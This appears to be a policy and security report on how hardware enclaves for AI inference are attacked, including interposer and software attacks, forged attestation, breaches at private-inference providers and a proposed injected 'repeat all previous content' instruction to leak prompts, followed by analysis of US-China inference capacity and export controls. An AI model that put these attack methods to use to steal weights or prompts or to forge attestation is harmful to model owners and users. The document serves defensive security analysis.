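The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to the server's memory modules. Intel sells this protection as SGX, for single programs, and TDX, for whole virtual machines. AMD's version for virtual machines is SEV-SNP. Researchers have attacked all three with interposers, small circuit boards placed between the processor and a memory module. The attacker also needs control of the server's system software, which a cloud operator already has.

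| Attack | Year | Cost of equipment | Memory type | Protections broken | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | About $50 | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | SGX | Theft of an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Theft of attestation keys and other signing keys |
| DDRop | 2026 | $159 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Control of protected machines and forged attestation on TDX |

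Battering RAM, an attack device built by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes it alongside WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, so operators of newer machines could still hope to be safe.

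TEE.fail ended that hope four weeks after WireTap's disclosure. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the technical term for an enclave.) Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), but the researchers built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. They took attestation keys from Intel machines that had every security update, and signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes, while others say 15. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside a laboratory.

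These attacks work because chip makers weakened the encryption to protect more memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers had stronger checks but could cover only 512 megabytes, while the server version can cover a terabyte. On servers, the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same result, so an attacker who records the traffic can learn to recognise values. The processor also can't check whether memory holds the latest data or an old copy.

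DDRop, an attack disclosed in September 2026, exploits the second weakness by making updates to memory disappear. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) list $159 of parts for the circuit board it uses, not counting research and labour, and have published the designs. The board runs at the memory's full speed, so it doesn't cause the slowdown that might have given earlier DDR5 devices away. Installing it takes one visit of a few minutes, and the attacker can do everything else through software. On Intel TDX, the team read a victim's memory and restored what they had changed, and the victim's attestation status remained normal.

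### A stolen attestation key works on other machines

An attacker who steals an attestation key can do more than one who copies a single enclave's data, because the key can be used to vouch for other machines. With a stolen key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a false attestation report for any computer, including one with no protection.

The false reports also undermine the protection of accelerators. Nvidia's report can show that an accelerator is genuine and in its protected mode, but the customer relies on the processor's enclave to confirm that this accelerator is the one doing the work. The researchers told SecurityWeek that protected virtual machines are the "trust anchor" for Nvidia's system. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report, paired it with a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer, and passed the checks while running an interface to a language model without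 any enclave.

Guards at a data centre therefore don't help a client that accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to impersonate a machine in the guarded building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design paper lists an uncompromised signing key among the cloud provider's responsibilities, but no provider can protect the keys in other people's servers.

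The attacker still has to get the data sent to the wrong machine, which a dishonest provider can do easily and an outsider may also manage. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into an attack that makes a client check a legitimate server but encrypt its data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, among other systems.

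Model weights face a similar danger. If a key management service releases the decryption key to any processor with a valid report, anyone who can forge a report and reach the service can also get the key. The owner can reduce this risk by releasing the key only to individual processors on an approved list. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain projects are introducing either such lists or checks that a machine is in a particular cloud.

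Customers of the large clouds can't always make that check. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, explains that a TDX report from one of Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines doesn't show that the machine belongs to Google. Anyone could run Google's published firmware on their own hardware and get a report that looks the same. Google was reportedly working on a remedy when the essay appeared. Microsoft's reports do identify its cloud, but customers can't confirm that the underlying layer Microsoft runs was built from the source code it published. Amazon's Nitro system makes Amazon the root of trust. The essay concludes that customers of all three still have to trust the operator.

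Intel has proposed a general solution called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. Resetting the processor gives it a new identity, so a key stolen before the reset would no longer match a valid endorsement. Intel had not released the tools when the essay was written.

### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD accept that these attacks work but say their products were never meant to stop them. Intel (2025) says its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data. It therefore planned no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities for WireTap or Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, for the same reason.

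The companies are being consistent, since Intel had published this limit in 2021. But many customers buy enclaves because they don't want to trust the operator, who has physical access to the machines. A promise that covers software attacks by a malicious operator, but not physical tampering by the same operator, is much narrower than "private even from the cloud provider".

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so a server bought today will have the weakness for as long as it runs. Intel offers a stricter mode on newer processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would also stop DDRop from tampering with another customer's virtual machine. It would not stop attackers from forging the attestation of their own machines.

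RAND set a higher standard for the most dangerous models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's security levels 4 and 5 (SL4 and SL5) require enclaves that protect against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say their current enclaves don't meet this requirement on their own, so the building's physical security has to provide the missing protection.

### Flaws that a host can exploit through software

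Confidential computing is supposed to stop a hostile operator who attacks only through software, but AMD's record against such attacks in 2026 is worse than its threat model suggests.

In January 2026, *StackWarp*, from the German cybersecurity research centre CISPA, described a flaw in five generations of AMD processors, Zen 1 to Zen 5. The flaw let CISPA's researchers interfere with a protected virtual machine without reading its unencrypted memory. AMD rated it as low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for the affected server processors had been available since July 2025.

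In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that gave a malicious host full access to the memory of protected virtual machines and let it forge their attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack needed only software and succeeded every time.

Some of the same researchers published a separate attack, Mior, in November. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior let the host read and change protected memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, the researchers made a malicious virtual machine produce the attestation report of a harmless one. The attack requires control of the hypervisor, the server's startup software and an attached device such as a graphics card. An ordinary intruder would find that difficult, but a cloud operator controls all three, and an AI server already contains suitable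 cards. The researchers tested only one processor model, from the Zen 5 generation, and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

Skyfall, published by researchers from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a disk encryption key from a protected virtual machine. The researchers made this easier by changing the test machine to pause when the key was in the right place, but they say a real attacker could instead run the victim's machine one step at a time.

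AMD can fix these flaws, which it can't do for the interposer attacks. Its first updates for Mior and Skyfall are dated 12 August, three months before publication. But it planned to give server makers the necessary platform firmware only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Operators then have to install it, so a customer who distrusts the operator still depends on the operator to patch promptly.

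The chipmakers also exclude some software attacks from their threat models. TDXRay, a research tool, lets a host trace which parts of memory a protected Intel machine uses. In a document also titled *TDXRay*, AMD says that all the techniques the tool uses fall outside the threat model for SEV-SNP, and advises programmers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets.

### Phala, NEAR AI and Venice

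The failures at commercial services have been more ordinary. Phala sells only inference that runs in enclaves, but according to Miller, the server that intruders breached was running in a developer bypass mode. The intruders also got into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the enclave's protection. Phala wasn't using the enclave properly, so the enclave itself did not fail. Miller thinks correct use should have stopped the attack that HD Moore's study uncovered.

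Because of the mistake, OpenRouter sent Phala no traffic after 11 November. It had previously supplied most of Phala's traffic, about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day. The open-source developer Steve Phillips had already reported a similar problem, in which production traffic passed through Phala software left in bypass mode.

At NEAR AI, the enclave worked, but the code inside it was flawed. SGLang, the serving software in the enclave, has a function for updating a model's weights that can run incoming data as code. An administrator's password is supposed to protect this function, but NEAR AI's configuration files never set one. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used a bug in NEAR AI's own proxy, the program that passes on outside requests, to reach one of SGLang's administrative functions and run malicious code. Customers could not have learned of the problem through attestation, because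 the server had started exactly the software it was supposed to.

Venice, which resells inference from providers such as NEAR AI and Phala, has the weakness described earlier, in which the reply key travels outside the encrypted request. Venice's server rewrites that part of every request, so an employee or intruder could swap the key and read the answers. KTibow, the security researcher who reported the flaw, said Venice or Phala could also add an instruction to repeat all previous content, so that the answer would include the user's side of the conversation. The weakness was in how the service exchanged keys around the enclave, which neither failed nor ran faulty code. Miller describes this as a possible attack and doesn't report that anyone has used it.

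Miller points out that providers with enclaves handle at most 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, yet one of the three providers OpenRouter removed was Phala, which uses enclaves. One company is too small a sample to show that enclaves make a service less secure. But the cases suggest that a small provider can put a lot of effort into attestation and still neglect passwords and debug settings.

### What outside auditors caught and missed

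Public code and attestation reports are supposed to let outsiders find such mistakes. One outside company, teemoon, came close at NEAR AI. It makes an Android app for the service and had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software images since July. Its reviewers noted in August that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only the proxy kept outside requests from reaching them. By teemoon's own account, the reviewers missed both steps that the attacker used, because they didn't realise that one of the functions could run code and didn't find the bug in the proxy.

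A password would have blocked the attack even with both bugs in place, but nobody seems to have treated its absence as urgent. A reviewer can justify restricting access to an administrative function without working out a complete attack. NEAR AI could have added the password in August with almost no effort.

Volunteers did worse with Venice. Miller counts four reviews since March that looked at the relevant code and missed the replaceable reply key, including one by Miller and two by Juraj Bednar, who had built a program to encrypt requests to Venice. If the reviews were independent and each had an even chance of finding the flaw, all four would miss it only one time in 16. But reviews by the same person, or by people who share methods, aren't independent, so four of them can provide much less assurance than four independent ones.

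Most auditing of private inference systems is unpaid. The only professional audit Miller found was zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack, software that Phala and NEAR AI both build on. No private inference provider Miller knows of offers rewards for reporting flaws. Auditors might catch more if providers paid them, but they are already finding problems that outsiders could not have seen in a closed service.

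### Whether an insider with physical access will win

Critics of confidential inference argue that a determined insider at a cloud host can always defeat it, because the weights have to be decrypted somewhere in the server and a senior executive could send a technician to open it. DDRop makes this argument more concrete, because the technician would need only a few minutes and a cheap device. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list tampering during delivery and government-compelled access as ways to install the device.

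Defenders reply that buying the device is a small part of carrying out the attack. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. It calls an interposer attack "loud" because someone has to get the equipment, bring it past the guards, install it on a running server and retrieve the data. Several people would probably know about the attack, and any of them could report it.

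Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, defends the technology in similar terms. In a passage the essay quotes, Glaze says its purpose is to make compelled disclosure of customer data "technically too expensive", and that a single whistleblower could destroy a multi-billion-dollar business. But Glaze also calls it a bad idea to treat the host as completely untrusted. On this view, enclaves reduce how much a customer has to trust the operator, but the customer still relies on guards and the operator's commercial self-interest.

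Defenders of confidential computing have a strong case when the attacker is a lone administrator. Without an enclave, that administrator can read a server's memory remotely. If the server uses an enclave and the known software flaws are patched, the administrator has to enter the building or recruit someone who can, and the host may catch them through cameras, entry records or hardware inspections.

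Confidential computing is weaker against the host's own management. An attack like DDRop can leave no trace visible to the customer, so the evidence is mostly camera footage, entry records and the device used in the attack, all of which the host controls. A developer that distrusts the cloud company itself needs independent inspectors, its own staff on site or its own building. Guarded sites built for SL5 combine some of these measures, but few services could justify the cost.

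A government may be able to use secret legal demands instead of sending someone into the building. The essay argues that these demands are the less visible threat, and cites the more than 11,000 national security letters that the US government issued in 2023. That example overstates the danger to prompts, because US law limits these letters to certain records, which don't include the contents of communications. An agency would need a different order to make a host change its systems. The essay also suggests that Intel and AMD probably keep their processors' root keys, which a government could demand, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

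Customers can spread their trust over several hosts, with opposite effects on secrecy and correctness. Suppose each of three hosts independently has a 5 percent chance of being under an attacker's control. If all three hold the same secret, the chance that at least one leaks it is

1 − 0.95^3 = 14 percent

If a customer sends the same question to all three hosts and compares the answers, an attacker has to control every host to change the result unnoticed. The chance of that is 0.05^3, or one in 8,000. But this exposes the question to three hosts instead of one. Cryptographic methods can split a secret so that no single host holds all of it, but they are slow and add a lot of network traffic.

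## How far inference capacity decides competition between states

A state needs chips to run a model, whether it stole the weights, trained the model itself or downloaded a free one. The amount of work it can get from the model depends on its inference capacity, the number of tokens its clusters can produce in a given time. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to limit China's computing power.

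Inference capacity determines how many copies of a model can work at once and how long each can reason about a problem. It also limits how much AI research a country's laboratories can automate and how many users abroad they can serve. Lennart Heim, in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), compares the copies to "virtual employees". A country with ten times the computing capacity can run about ten times as many of them.

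### From chips to agents

The number of AI agents that a cluster can keep busy is

agents = (chips × tokens per second per chip × 86,400) ÷ (tokens per task × tasks per agent per day)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, can serve as an example. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its size for the research group Epoch AI from satellite images of its cooling equipment. They think it runs about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, which together match about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s.

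The other numbers are assumptions. Suppose the site can produce 500 tokens per second for each H100-equivalent, a task takes one million tokens, and an agent completes five tasks a day.

1. The site produces 81,000 × 500 = 40.5 million tokens per second.
2. Over a day, that comes to about 3.5 trillion tokens.
3. At one million tokens each, it can complete 3.5 million tasks a day.
4. At five tasks per agent, it can run 700,000 agents.

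Cottier and Bye estimate that the site has between 36,000 and 141,000 H100-equivalents, which would be enough to run about 310,000 to 1.2 million agents. The number of agents depends just as much on the other assumptions. If each task needs ten times as much reasoning as assumed, the same site can run only 70,000.

A state can increase its inference capacity by lowering the cost per token as well as by buying more chips. The number of tokens it can afford is its budget divided by the cost per token. With $1 billion a year and a cost of $1 per million tokens, it gets 1,000 trillion tokens a year. It can double that by spending another $1 billion a year on more of the same chips, or by halving the cost to 50 cents per million tokens.

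An advantage in programming methods may not last as long as an advantage in chips, because a rival can copy a published method but not a building full of accelerators. If a country with 14 times as many chips adopts the same method, it regains its 14-fold lead.

### The case for restricting inference chips

Early US controls targeted the chips that developers need to train large models. In *Ban the H20*, a 2025 guest post in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Somala argued that these controls missed chips suited to inference. An accelerator generating text spends so much time reading memory that it typically uses only about 10 percent of its arithmetic power, compared with 30 to 50 percent in training. A chip with weak arithmetic and fast memory can therefore be very good for inference even if it is poor for training.

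Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with US export limits. Its memory was faster than the H100's, and it generated up to 20 percent more tokens per second in some inference work. Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, and most of them probably went to China.

Somala favors restricting such chips mainly because inference now helps produce better models. Reasoning models write training material for later models, and agents can design and run AI experiments. If their discoveries make the next agents better researchers, a small early lead in capacity could grow into a large one. Delay also weakens a ban, because the chips a rival already has stay useful for inference for years, long after they are too old for training.

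Heim worries less about which country has the best model than about which has the capacity to use AI widely. He expected China to match American models in 2025 but argued that this would not be decisive. China can concentrate its chips on one training run and still lack the capacity to use AI across its economy.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives more weight to model quality. It argues that laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments and find better algorithms. Anthropic thinks tighter controls and action against distillation could give the United States and its allies a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028. It hopes they would then set the rules for AI and be better placed to draw China into safety talks. In the paper's other scenario, China stays nearly level and uses AI for repression and cyberattacks.

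Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from the policies it recommends. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of unfounded confidence and an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. Anthropic does address the objection that scarcity makes Chinese laboratories more inventive. It replies that better algorithms multiply computing power and can't replace it, but this doesn't establish how fast an advantage compounds.

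### The case that controls achieve little

By Somala's arithmetic, if China has one-fifteenth of the United States' hardware but runs models 30 times more efficiently, it can do twice as much inference. Somala used this to argue that every chip sold to China is worth more than it seems, but critics of the controls can also use it to argue that programmers can overcome a hardware ban.

The figure of 30 is doubtful, though. Somala based it on DeepSeek's R1 model costing about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1, which is the same ratio as their list prices in early 2025 ($2.19 and $60 per million output tokens). OpenAI's price included its profit margin, so the real difference in efficiency was probably smaller. DeepSeek also published its methods, which let American companies use them.

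Scarce computing capacity has changed how Chinese companies work. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, they adapted by processing very large batches of requests and splitting the stages of inference between machines. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that efficient open models and Chinese chips could eventually put China at the centre of AI development.

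*China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, argues that a unified national grid and cheap wind and solar power will give China cheaper inference, while American data centres wait for grid connections. It cites an analysis by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that US grid operators can expect to serve only about 28 percent of the data-centre capacity now requesting a connection. Cheap power helps most when a country has enough chips to use it, and China so far does not have enough.

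Other critics want to sell the chips because they think sales would keep China dependent on Nvidia. They argue that Chinese developers who write their software for Nvidia's products will go on needing them, and that cutting off sales sends those developers' money and engineering effort to Huawei. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this position.

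Weak Chinese software gives the argument some support. Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. But the argument holds only if the Chinese government lets companies become dependent on Western chips, and its recent decisions suggest that it won't.

### How large the gap is

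Published estimates of the American lead over China range between about 2:1 and 26:1, largely because they count different things. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts accelerators, while *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) adds up the power capacity of all data centres. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's chip plans compares one year's production at Huawei and Nvidia.

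| Source | What it compares | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everlyn and colleagues | Power capacity of all data centres, 2026 | 56 GW | Over 24 GW | 2.3 |
| CSIS | Number of accelerators, end of 2025 | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3.1 |
| RAND | Share of computing capacity, 2025 | 77% | 12% | 6.4 |
| Cottier and Bye | Colossus 2 and Horinger, in H100-equivalents | About 1.1 million | 81,000 | 14 |
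| Epoch AI | Chips that Nvidia and Huawei will make in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million | 880,000 | 26 |

The power figures include buildings full of ordinary web servers, so they understate the gap in AI. Counting accelerators also understates it, because old and new chips count equally. Heim writes of "roughly 10 times" more American capacity, but the shares in the same commentary work out to 6.4 times. The production figures overstate the gap between the two countries' inference capacity, since Nvidia sells worldwide and China also uses foreign chips and domestic ones from other companies.

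Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, is the largest in the world and could run nearly ten million agents under the assumptions above. But comparing single sites is more informative about training than about inference, because a large training run works best in one place, while a country can spread inference over many small clusters. Somala notes that Chinese companies bought many chips in 2023 and left them scattered across sites that were poorly suited to training but still good for inference. By August 2026, Horinger had used only about 11 percent of the 910C chips Huawei had sold.

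Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will grow by about three quarters, to 141,000 H100-equivalents, by early 2028. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued for another 15 months, it would more than quadruple, and Horinger, even with its projected growth, would fall from 7 percent of the largest site's capacity to about 3 percent.

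### The shortage of fast memory

Most of these comparisons measure arithmetic, but generating tokens also depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and Huawei is closer to Nvidia on that measure. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Based on Epoch's estimated mix of models, their combined memory speed would be about 3.9 million terabytes per second. If each of the 5.9 million chips Nvidia is expected to make reads 8 terabytes per second, like its B300, Nvidia's total would be about 47 million, or 12 times Huawei's. That is less than half the gap in arithmetic.

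Price further narrows the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's new 950DT will cost $20,000, half as much as Nvidia's B300. The 950DT also reads memory half as fast, so at those prices a buyer who cares only about memory speed would get the same value from either chip, before allowing for Nvidia's better software.

However, Huawei can't make enough of these chips because they need high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese factories produce little of it. Huawei has probably turned to slower memory for half of its 2026 output and designed those chips for the first stage of inference, when the model processes the prompt and memory speed matters less. It keeps the faster memory for chips that generate the answer.

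Inference tolerates weak arithmetic, but it depends on high-bandwidth memory, the component that China finds hardest to obtain. This weakens the argument that inference suits China's older technology. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its computing output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Somala warned in 2025 about China's inference capacity, but *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes that export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030.

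### Chinese models on Chinese chips

Hugging Face reports that Chinese-made chips have begun to serve popular models. According to Somala, DeepSeek has shown that Huawei's Ascend 910C, the main chip at Horinger, can reach 60 percent of an H100's inference performance if programmers tune the software for it. But SemiAnalysis reported that Western hardware still produced most of DeepSeek's tokens, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model.

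A company that moves its models to Huawei's chips depends less on Nvidia, but it doesn't close the gap in capacity if those chips need more electricity and more engineers to do the same work.

Chip supply is still the main limit on China's inference capacity. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home. The Global Times says that Sugon 8000, a new Chinese cluster with 100,000 accelerators, could meet 5 to 10 percent of the country's demand for tokens if used only for inference. If that estimate is right, one to two million such chips could meet all of today's demand. Huawei alone had sold about 1.5 million AI chips by March 2026, though many are older and companies also need chips for training. China may therefore be able to meet much of its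 current demand for AI, but demand will rise quickly if agents take over more work.

### Chinese models on American chips

China doesn't need its own servers to reach users abroad, because anyone can download an open model and run it. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how American-owned data centres help Chinese models spread. At least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Nvidia also publishes tools that help customers run Chinese models on its chips.

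A Chinese laboratory can gain users in Brazil or Indonesia while an American cloud company pays for the accelerators, which counts against Heim's claim that a shortage of chips limits China's influence abroad. Bresnick argues that these deployments also earn money for Chinese developers and serve China's aim of becoming the leading AI supplier, especially to poorer countries.

The American host still has most of the practical control. It can withdraw the model, keeps part of the revenue and decides who may read the prompts, although Dragos found that some American hosts passed full or partial prompts back to a Chinese laboratory. China gains influence over which models people use, but no clusters it could redirect to its own needs in a crisis.

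The route also depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their weights. Anthropic says they have begun to withhold the weights of their best models. A company that does this has to run inference for its customers itself, so its access to chips limits how many foreign customers it can serve.

### The export rules at the end of 2026

The US has both tightened and relaxed its chip export rules. In January 2026, the government relaxed its rules for Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, and began reviewing export applications case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that the chips, which are made in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff. The government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

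Beijing restricted the entry of H200 chips, which supporters of export controls had expected to reach China in large numbers. The US Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) had warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that companies had to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

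An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100 and has faster memory, so the H200s in Hong Kong have more than seven times the capacity of Horinger, or two thirds of Huawei's output for the year. If the Chinese government believed that inference capacity in 2026 would decide the competition, it would be unlikely to leave them in storage. It seems to value a domestic chip industry more. This makes it less likely that China can be kept dependent on foreign chips, and suggests that the government expects the competition to last long enough for Huawei to improve.

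On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of the chips and related products there in the previous quarter.

Two days later, a stricter rule on remote access took effect. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced chip could rent one in another country, because US law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models this way in Southeast Asia. The US Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the new rule should stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the existing limits.

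The rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) requires exporters to obtain a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It formally scraps most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including a category that would have put some model weights under export control.

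The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a data centre can provide roughly 760 of them without a licence. Under the earlier assumptions, that is enough for about 6,500 agents. The measure leaves out memory speed, which made the H20 so good at inference. A chip like the H20 scores about a seventh as much as the H100, so it would use up the allowance far more slowly, if the rule covers it at all.

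The rule concerns computing power supplied to Chinese companies. It probably doesn't apply to an American host that downloads a Chinese model and serves it to customers in Europe, because the host is supplying computing power to those customers.

### Smuggling and other leaks

Chips also reach China despite the controls. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. At Epoch AI's price of about $40,000 for a B300 chip, that sum would buy at most 62,000 chips, and fewer after paying for the rest of each server. Even so, this one alleged scheme could have supplied computing power on the scale of Horinger.

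A bigger leak than smuggling came through an ordinary supplier. According to Heim, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC failed to check a customer properly and made about three million pieces of advanced silicon for Huawei through a Chinese intermediary. Huawei could turn them into chips with the computing power of about a million H100s. Heim put even the high estimates of smuggling at the time in the tens of thousands of chips.

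Smugglers can also bring in chip parts, such as memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will build about 80,000 of its new 950DT chips in 2026 with smuggled memory, and about 430,000 of the older 910Cs with a mix of stockpiled memory and memory smuggled in 2025. Even a large increase in smuggling would not make Huawei competitive. If it smuggled ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as China produced, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

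These leaks are large, but they don't show that the controls have failed. Smuggled and rented chips cost more and their supply is less reliable, and the gap in total capacity is still wide. The leaks also make it harder to judge what Chinese laboratories could achieve with only the chips the rules allow.

### What would settle the disagreement

The gap hardly matters for some purposes. Under the earlier assumptions, an intelligence service that wanted 10,000 agents to search foreign networks for flaws would need about 1.4 percent of Horinger's capacity. Controls can't realistically keep China from getting that much. They have more effect on uses that need millions of agents, such as automating office work across an economy.

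AI research could fall into either group, and here the two sides differ most. Suppose the pace of progress depends on computing power in this way:

ratio of pace = (ratio of computing power)^a

Suppose a country's rate of progress is proportional to its computing power raised to the power a. With ten times the computing power, a country progresses ten times as fast if a is 1, about twice as fast if a is 0.3, and only 26 percent faster if a is 0.1. Anthropic's argument for a growing lead holds only if a is fairly high, while critics who stress ingenuity and shared methods in effect assume it is low.

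The importance of inference capacity to competition between states depends partly on how much of the recent improvement in AI models came from inference spending, for which there is no good public estimate. Laboratories use inference to let models reason for longer, generate training material and run research agents. If these uses account for most of the improvement, restricting chips like the H20 slows a rival's development of better models as well as its deployment of them. If most of the improvement comes from training methods that soon spread, inference capacity matters mainly for deploying finished models, as Heim argues.

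The evidence so far fits both views. In May 2026, Anthropic said the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. That is a short lead for a country with several times the computing power, and critics can take it as a sign that *a* is low. Anthropic attributes the short lead to distillation, smuggling and chips rented abroad, which would mean that the true effect of the controls has yet to appear.

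The remote-access rule makes that explanation easier to test. The case for compounding strengthens if the government enforces the rule and Chinese models fall further behind, and weakens if those models stay a few months behind while the gap in chips widens, unless distillation has increased in the meantime. Somala estimates that export controls need one to two years to take full effect, so a fair comparison is unlikely before late 2027.

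## Whether to host inference in other countries

The United States restricts the inference capacity that China can buy, yet American companies are building inference clusters in other countries. These clusters bring in customers and income. They also put accelerators, model weights and users' prompts within reach of governments whose relations with the United States may worsen.

### Why inference moves towards its users

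A developer can train a model wherever electricity is cheap, but users wait for the results of inference. Brookings cites faster responses and lower bandwidth costs as reasons to host inference near users.

Distance adds little to the time a long written answer takes. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip between Abu Dhabi and New York, some 11,000 kilometres apart, takes at least 0.11 seconds. An answer of 300 tokens at 50 tokens per second takes six seconds, so the distance adds about 2 percent. The delay matters more in spoken conversation, or for an agent that sends 200 requests one after another, where it adds 22 seconds.

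Data rules can be a stronger reason than latency to host inference abroad. Saudi and Emirati rules favor hosting inside the country, especially for government and regulated industries, according to War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025). A developer that wants a Gulf ministry as a customer may have to run its model in the Gulf, even if the connection to a data center in Virginia is fast enough.

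### What the host state can do

| Power of the host state | Harm to the developer's country | Harm to countries that rely on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access: police or recruited staff can enter the building | Copied weights, altered models | Prompts read, answers altered |
| Legal power over staff and data: courts or ministries can demand records or software changes | Its own companies' prompts read, forced help in copying weights | Prompts read, answers censored or altered |
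| Control of electricity, network links and permits | Lost capacity, pressure in a dispute | Lost service |

For the developer's country, the most serious of these harms is theft of the weights, because nobody can take back a stolen copy. Countries that only use the cluster have no weights to lose, so their bigger risks are that someone reads their prompts or cuts off their access. Two governments may also be able to get their data. If a Kenyan hospital uses an American company's model hosted in Abu Dhabi, the UAE can search the building and American authorities can demand the data under the CLOUD Act.

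A host country's leverage from being able to cut service depends on how much of a developer's capacity it holds. A developer that could do without 2 percent of its accelerators would have to take a government's demands seriously if 30 percent were in that country. Brookings compares this to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it doubts that AI data centres will become as concentrated. The host also needs replacement chips and new models from abroad, so a cut-off would hurt both sides.

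Brookings considers it especially risky to put training and research sites abroad. A site that only serves customers is easier to replace because other sites run the same model, but its copy of the weights is just as valuable to a thief.

### The Gulf agreements and the export rule of July 2026

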